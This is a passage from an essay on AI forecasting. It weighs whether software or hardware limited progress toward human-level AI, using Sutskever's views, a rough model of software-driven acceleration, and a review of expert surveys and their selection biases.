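If better methods explain most of the forecast's error, a developer might gain more by looking for further improvements in methods than by buying more chips. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel (2025) interviewed the AlexNet co-author, who by then ran the company Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said scaling appealed to companies as a low-risk investment because they knew that the same recipe with more data and chips would produce a better model. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what AI could do. He thought the field was returning to research, "just with big computers".

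Sutskever said that computing was the bottleneck in the 1990s because people had good ideas but could only demonstrate them on a scale that convinced nobody. By 2025, he thought researchers had enough compute to test almost any idea. He noted that AlexNet used two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he compared to about two modern ones. He also cited ResNet, an influential image network from 2015, and doubted that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, had been an especially large project either.

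Sutskever thought models lacked a way to generalize as well as people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution might explain that, since good eyesight and movement mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming from so few examples, because nobody did either until recently. Sutskever inferred that people have a better learning method and that AI could have it too. He cautioned that human neurons might "do more compute than we think", in which case matching them could be harder. Beniaguev's work on single neurons raised the same uncertainty about the brain estimates.

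Patel raised the best objection to Sutskever's view in the interview. Researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, not on the strength of its first experiments, so a company with fifty promising ideas may need a lot of computing to find out which one is the next transformer. Patel also mentioned estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, while Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever, whose company's strategy depended on his being right about this, answered that larger companies divide their computing among many products and projects, and that a really different idea doesn't need the largest possible test. He accepted that more computing helps to build the best system, especially when everybody uses the same methods.

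Developers' behaviour since then fits that concession better than a return to small experiments. Epoch AI found that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. This shows that the buyers didn't think they already had enough hardware. It doesn't refute Sutskever, since companies also need chips to serve customers and may be buying more for lack of a better idea of how to spend the money.

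### Could better software keep coming without more chips?

If ideas are the limit, as Sutskever argues, and AI can supply them, software alone might drive an intelligence explosion. Davidson's model included some feedback of this kind, and it moved his median date by only ten years.

The growth rates above allow a rough calculation of whether the effect could be larger. Suppose that the yearly input to research is a mixture of compute and labour, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. These weights mean that a laboratory with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. Suppose also that compute for experiments grows 3.6-fold a year and the labour of human researchers 1.6-fold. Research input then grows

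3.6^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.2-fold a year.

Algorithms became three times more efficient each year in return, which is 1.4 doublings in efficiency for every doubling in research input. Now freeze the hardware and let AI do all the research. Each doubling in efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. But without more compute for experiments, twice the labour raises research input by only 0.6 of a doubling, which yields

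0.6 × 1.4 ≈ 0.83 doublings in efficiency.

Since this is less than one, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and progress slows down.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse the result. If labour's weight is more than about two thirds, each round is larger than the last and progress accelerates. Better algorithms also make AI researchers more capable, besides reducing the compute needed to run them. If each doubling in efficiency is therefore worth two doublings in labour, the 0.83 becomes about 1.7 and progress accelerates strongly.

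But the threefold rate comes from years when hardware was growing quickly, and software might not improve as fast if hardware were frozen. With the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for small models, at most 1.5-fold a year, the 0.83 falls to about 0.3, and software progress would fade quickly unless the AI researchers were far more capable than one would expect from their numbers. However, developers in those years were mostly looking for methods that worked on large models, and a laboratory that could not buy more chips would have good reason to look for other methods.

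## Did experts agree? Surveys and collected opinions

Cotra, Yudkowsky and Sutskever each gave their own reading of the evidence, and the views of a few prominent people can't show what the field as a whole believed. The most direct report of a shared view comes from Muehlhauser, who wrote in 2016 that most AI scientists he had spoken to seemed to expect software, not hardware, to be the main bottleneck. He gave the example of the honeybee. Computers had probably had a bee's processing power for quite a while, but nobody knew how to build tiny robots that could survive on their own outdoors, find their own energy and build a home together.

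Muehlhauser didn't say how many scientists he had spoken to or how he had chosen them. Like the Dartmouth proposal, the scientists' view leaves open whether hardware is sufficient. Surveys of expert opinion on AI go back to 1972, but they mostly asked when human-level AI would arrive and seldom asked what was delaying it.

### Two issues of IEEE Spectrum

IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 issue on the singularity collected the opinions of ten well-known people from technology and science. Only three of them, John Casti, Eric Hahn and Jim Fruchterman, expected a singularity within 70 years, according to *The Singularity: An IEEE Spectrum Special Report* (2008), a blog post about the issue. The singularity is a stronger idea than human-level AI, so a person could reject it and still expect machines as clever as people.

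Nine years later, in *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), IEEE Spectrum asked a different group when computers would be as capable as the brain. The magazine didn't directly ask in either issue whether hardware was sufficient, but some people brought it up. The table sorts all ten answers from 2008 and nine from 2017 by the obstacle each person named. Bostrom and Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of IBM's Watson system, each named two.

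| Obstacle | June 2008 | June 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding or techniques | Hofstadter, Pinker | Bostrom, Marcus |
| Computing hardware | Nobody | Bostrom, Puri, Schmidhuber |
| Bodies, experience or human qualities | Hawkins, Moore | Puri |
| No clear path | Bell | Nobody |
| None named | Casti, Dyson, Fruchterman, Hahn, Rodgers | Brooks, Hanson, Kurzweil, Mead, Rothblatt |

About half of each group named no obstacle. T. J. Rodgers, who ran a chip company, only compared the singularity to extraterrestrial life, which he thought we would have seen by now if it existed. Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, called himself a sceptic and said he didn't know why, though he mentioned that human development involves more than intellect, such as the ability to handle things with our fingers.

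The psychologist Steven Pinker was the only one of the ten to address computing power directly, saying it was "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". Hofstadter doubted the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries, and thought its believers greatly underestimated how complex intelligence was. Jeff Hawkins, who founded a company that models computer memory on the human neocortex, expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps quite soon. He rejected only runaway growth, arguing that intelligence depends on experience and training, and that exponential growth uses up resources.

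The same issue carried a disagreement about hardware. In an article on consciousness, the journalist John Horgan multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by ten signals a second to get 10¹⁶ operations per second, and expected supercomputers to pass that within a decade. The K computer had done so by 2013. Horgan also reported an objection from the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who suspected that genes, hormones and other processes compute too, and that the brain's total power might be many orders of magnitude greater.

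Hardware came up more often in 2017, although computers had become much faster. Bostrom said the brain still compared favourably with machines, since the cortex might do 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second on 20 watts. In 1998 his range for the whole brain had been 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷. He thought machines would roughly match the brain before too long, but that progress in algorithms was harder to predict. The psychologist Gary Marcus was more definite about software. He said existing techniques were too weak for hard problems in language and common sense, and that machines might need 20 to 50 years to read and reason as fluently as people.

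Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, came closest to Moravec's old position. He observed that computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse's first working machine, which ran at about one operation per second. Over 75 years that makes

10^(75/5) = 10¹⁵ times cheaper.

He expected cheap devices with the raw power of a human brain soon, and said researchers already knew how to give machines curiosity and creativity. But he put the computing power of all 10 billion human brains at no more than 10³⁰ operations per second, or 10²⁰ each. That ceiling is 100,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate. If the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, hardware that meets his ceiling would become cheap 25 years later than hardware that meets Carlsmith's estimate.

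Rodney Brooks appears in both issues. In 2008 he wrote that faster computers had made many problems easier but that AI also needed fundamental breakthroughs, and he strongly suspected AI would not arrive before 2030. He thought matching a young child's vision, language, dexterity and social understanding might take 10 years or 100. In 2017 he said, without giving a reason, that machines as intelligent and conscious as people were well over 100 years away. His forecast had grown longer during the years when deep learning took off.

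### Surveys that asked for a date

Magazine editors choose contributors who are interesting to read, so a survey with a defined group and a known response rate gives better evidence of expert opinion. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes its own survey and several earlier ones. The dates below aren't strictly comparable because the surveys defined human-level AI differently.

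| Survey | People asked | Answers | Date for an even chance | Hardware question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | British and American computer scientists in or near AI | 67 | Median answer of 50 years, or about 2022 | None reported |
| AI@50, 2006 | People at a Dartmouth anniversary conference | 123 | Median answer of over 50 years | None reported |
| AGI-09, 2009 | People at a conference on human-level AI | 21 | 2040 to pass the Turing test | Whether AI needs exotic computers |
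| Oxford, 2011 | People at a conference on machine intelligence | 35 (41%) | 2050 | None |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Two conference audiences, a Greek AI association and 100 highly cited authors | 170 (31%) | 2040 | One choice in a list of 17 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Authors at two leading AI conferences | 738 (17%) | 2060 | Effect on past progress |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | Effect on past progress |

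The strongest agreement that knowledge was missing came at AI@50, where the organizers asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought. Of the 89 people who answered, 84 (94 percent) thought we did not yet understand them well enough. But the question was about copying the brain's methods, so people who agreed on it could still have disagreed about hardware.

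In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) report that they asked in the AGI-09 survey whether human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), would require quantum computing or "hypercomputing", meaning hypothetical machines that could solve problems no ordinary computer can. This was the survey's only question about hardware, and it concerned the kind of computer needed, not whether ordinary computers were fast enough.

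Their more informative question was what would happen if somebody spent $100 billion a year on AGI research, which could have paid for enormous computers. Most respondents didn't expect a large benefit. Many thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and several thought the money would slow progress by turning researchers into fundraisers and administrators. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere because the respondents who expressed them stood to gain from the funding.

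The doubts look weaker after the 2010s, when much of the growth in training compute came from developers spending more. But the respondents were partly worried that a single huge programme would back the wrong approach, and in 2009 that could still have happened. The academic version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), also reports strong disagreement among them about dates and even about which milestones would come first. Most preferred to combine several approaches, which was the closest they came to agreeing on method.

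Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) handed out the Oxford poll, reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, at their institute's conference on 16 January 2011. The poll defined human-level AI as a machine that can substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, which is almost the same definition this dispute requires. The median dates were 2028 for a 10 percent chance of human-level AI, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2150 for a 90 percent chance. Half of the dates given for a 50 percent chance fell between 2040 and 2080, and the latest was 3050.

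None of the poll's eight questions concerned hardware, so any agreement about it has to be inferred from other answers. For one question, respondents named a milestone after which human-level AI should follow within five years. Of the 24 replies that Sandberg and Bostrom list, most name an ability, such as passing the Turing test, or the emulation of some animal. Only one mentions computing power, listing quantum computers, "exaflop per dollar conventional computers" and the intelligence of a toddler. If "exaflop per dollar" meant 10¹⁸ operations for each dollar, a rented H100 had reached it by March 2026, but if it meant 10¹⁸ operations per second for each dollar, hardware was still about 60 million times too expensive.

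The other useful question was how closely the first human-level AI would resemble a brain. Eight people expected an emulation or something close to it, twelve a design inspired by biology, and twelve something completely artificial. Emulation needs far more computing than Moravec's functional estimate, so a group this divided about the method probably didn't agree on how much hardware was enough.

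### Faster hardware as one choice among seventeen

Müller and Bostrom came closer to asking about hardware. Their 2012–13 survey gave respondents a list of approaches and asked which might contribute most to a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose as many as they liked.

| Choice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
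| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms learned from studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Completely unknown methods | 32.5% |

Hardware came fifth, and the four choices above it were all sources of better software or understanding. This fits the view that software mattered more, but the gap is small. The answers also don't show who thought the hardware was already sufficient. Someone who left the box empty may have thought so, or may have expected faster machines to arrive on schedule.

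The small differences are also not very reliable. In the same table, 17.8 percent of respondents chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only 4.1 percent said there would never be an even chance of such a machine. Either many respondents misunderstood the list or someone mislabelled a row.

### What if computing had become cheaper more slowly?

AI Impacts asked about hardware much more directly in a survey it first ran in 2016 and repeated in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results. Respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the previous decade if there had been only half as much of one input. The five inputs were researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

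The respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less research effort and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Grace and colleagues plotted the medians in a chart without listing the numbers, and they stressed that the estimates for the five inputs were fairly similar. In their view, this counts against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress. It counts at least as much against the view that algorithms are.

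Hardware may have come first partly because of how the question defined half. For the cost of computing, it meant half as far on a logarithmic scale. If a dollar bought 100 times as much computing at the end of the decade as at the start, the imagined improvement would be

√100 = 10 times.

Researchers would then have a tenth of the computing per dollar that they actually had, so respondents were comparing a tenfold cut in computing per dollar with a halving of effort. An unusually large number also answered 0 or 100 percent, which made Grace and colleagues suspect that some had misunderstood the question.

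Even a perfect answer would explain only past progress, not whether existing hardware was sufficient. A researcher who believed that cheap chips drove most of the progress between 2013 and 2023 could also believe that the chips of 2023 were already good enough, while one who thought algorithms had mattered more could still expect the next step to take far bigger machines.

The surveys are better known for their dates, which are sensitive to wording. In the journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), respondents gave an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, down from 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in 2016. Other respondents to the same survey answered a question that sounds nearly the same, but about every occupation instead of every task, and their answers gave 2116. If changing "task" to "occupation" can move the date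 by 69 years, agreement between two surveys on a year like 2050 doesn't mean much.

AI Impacts also ran the survey in 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace posted in October 2025, the results were still to come.

### Who counted as an expert

Each survey's results depended partly on who was counted as an expert. One of the 21 people in the AGI-09 survey was a patent attorney and six were doctoral students, though all but four said they were doing AI research. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* warns that people at an AGI conference are probably much more optimistic than the rest of the field. Only eight of the Oxford respondents worked in AI and robotics, and another six were philosophers. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt".

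Muehlhauser thought that only the part of Müller and Bostrom's survey sent to the 100 most cited living AI authors avoided these problems. Twenty-nine replied, and their median estimate for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050. The group is well defined, but 29 people are too few to reveal much about a divided field.

The AI Impacts surveys leave far less room for selection bias than a survey at a specialist conference. In 2023 the group wrote to every author it could reach from six leading venues, offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions about AI would not be more likely to answer. Some bias is still possible. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to reply as the average person contacted.

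However, AI researchers aren't obviously the right experts on whether hardware is sufficient, since they have no special knowledge of how much computing the brain does. Chip designers know what machines will cost, but Moore, Rodgers and Carver Mead, the three in the IEEE Spectrum collections, didn't say whether the machines were fast enough.

Forecasting is another separate skill. Even on a fairly concrete question, the median forecasts of three groups differed by up to nine years in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predictions, said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

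### How a small circle could look like a consensus

Many of the works that discuss hardware and software come from people who knew each other. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the emulation roadmap and ran the Oxford poll. Muehlhauser led the Singularity Institute before he reviewed forecasts for Open Philanthropy, and he wrote that his review relied heavily on AI Impacts. Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, had done research for the Singularity Institute, and in her paper on the 2023 survey she thanks Carlsmith and Cotra for their help. The view that software determines when human-level AI will arrive spread through some of the same organizations.

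Survey respondents came from these circles too. Of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, 115 had attended conferences that one or both of them organized or hosted. The response rates were 49 and 65 percent for the conference groups, but 10 percent for the Greek association and 29 percent for the most cited authors. The combined median of 2040 therefore mostly reflects the views of people who were already interested enough in the subject to attend a conference on it.

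A simple formula shows how much this matters. If n people's errors have an average correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their answers is about as informative as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With 35 people and an invented correlation of 0.2, that comes to 4.5. A thousand people with the same correlation would be worth about 5. More respondents from the same circle add very little, and neither does a larger survey if everybody in the field has read the same books.

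Muehlhauser found it interesting that simple extrapolations of computing trends agreed so closely with expert surveys, with both pointing to the middle decades of the century. But he thought Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts had been famous long enough to influence the experts' answers, so the two kinds of evidence weren't independent.

Individual estimates are also repeated from one source to another. Moravec's estimate for the brain reappears in the work of Bostrom, Kurzweil and Grace, and Muehlhauser cited Grace's result in 2016. All five sources rest on one calculation about the retina, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

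Few people worked on these questions, so they had little choice but to cite each other. The number of works repeating a claim is therefore a poor measure of how many people had checked it. The shared view could still be right, and these people often criticized each other's estimates in detail.

### Agreement about software, but not about hardware

The evidence suggests experts broadly agreed that faster computers alone would not produce human-level AI. Moravec and Kurzweil, the best-known optimists about hardware, both thought somebody still had to develop the software. Nearly everyone at AI@50 who answered the question thought important knowledge about the brain was missing. Experts also seem to have widely agreed that cheaper computing helps, since the respondents in 2023 thought progress would have suffered noticeably without it.

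Agreement that the hardware was already sufficient is much harder to find. Rose and Bostrom said publicly that machines still fell short of the brain in some way, and in 2017 AI Impacts gave only a 30 percent chance that human-level hardware existed. Experts disagreed about dates by a century or more. They also disagreed about whether to copy the brain, which largely determines how much computing they would need.

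None of the survey questions described here is directly about whether existing hardware is sufficient for human-level AI. A direct question would be whether researchers could still build human-level AI if computers never became faster or cheaper. It would also have to specify whether existing machines must only run the finished program or also train it.
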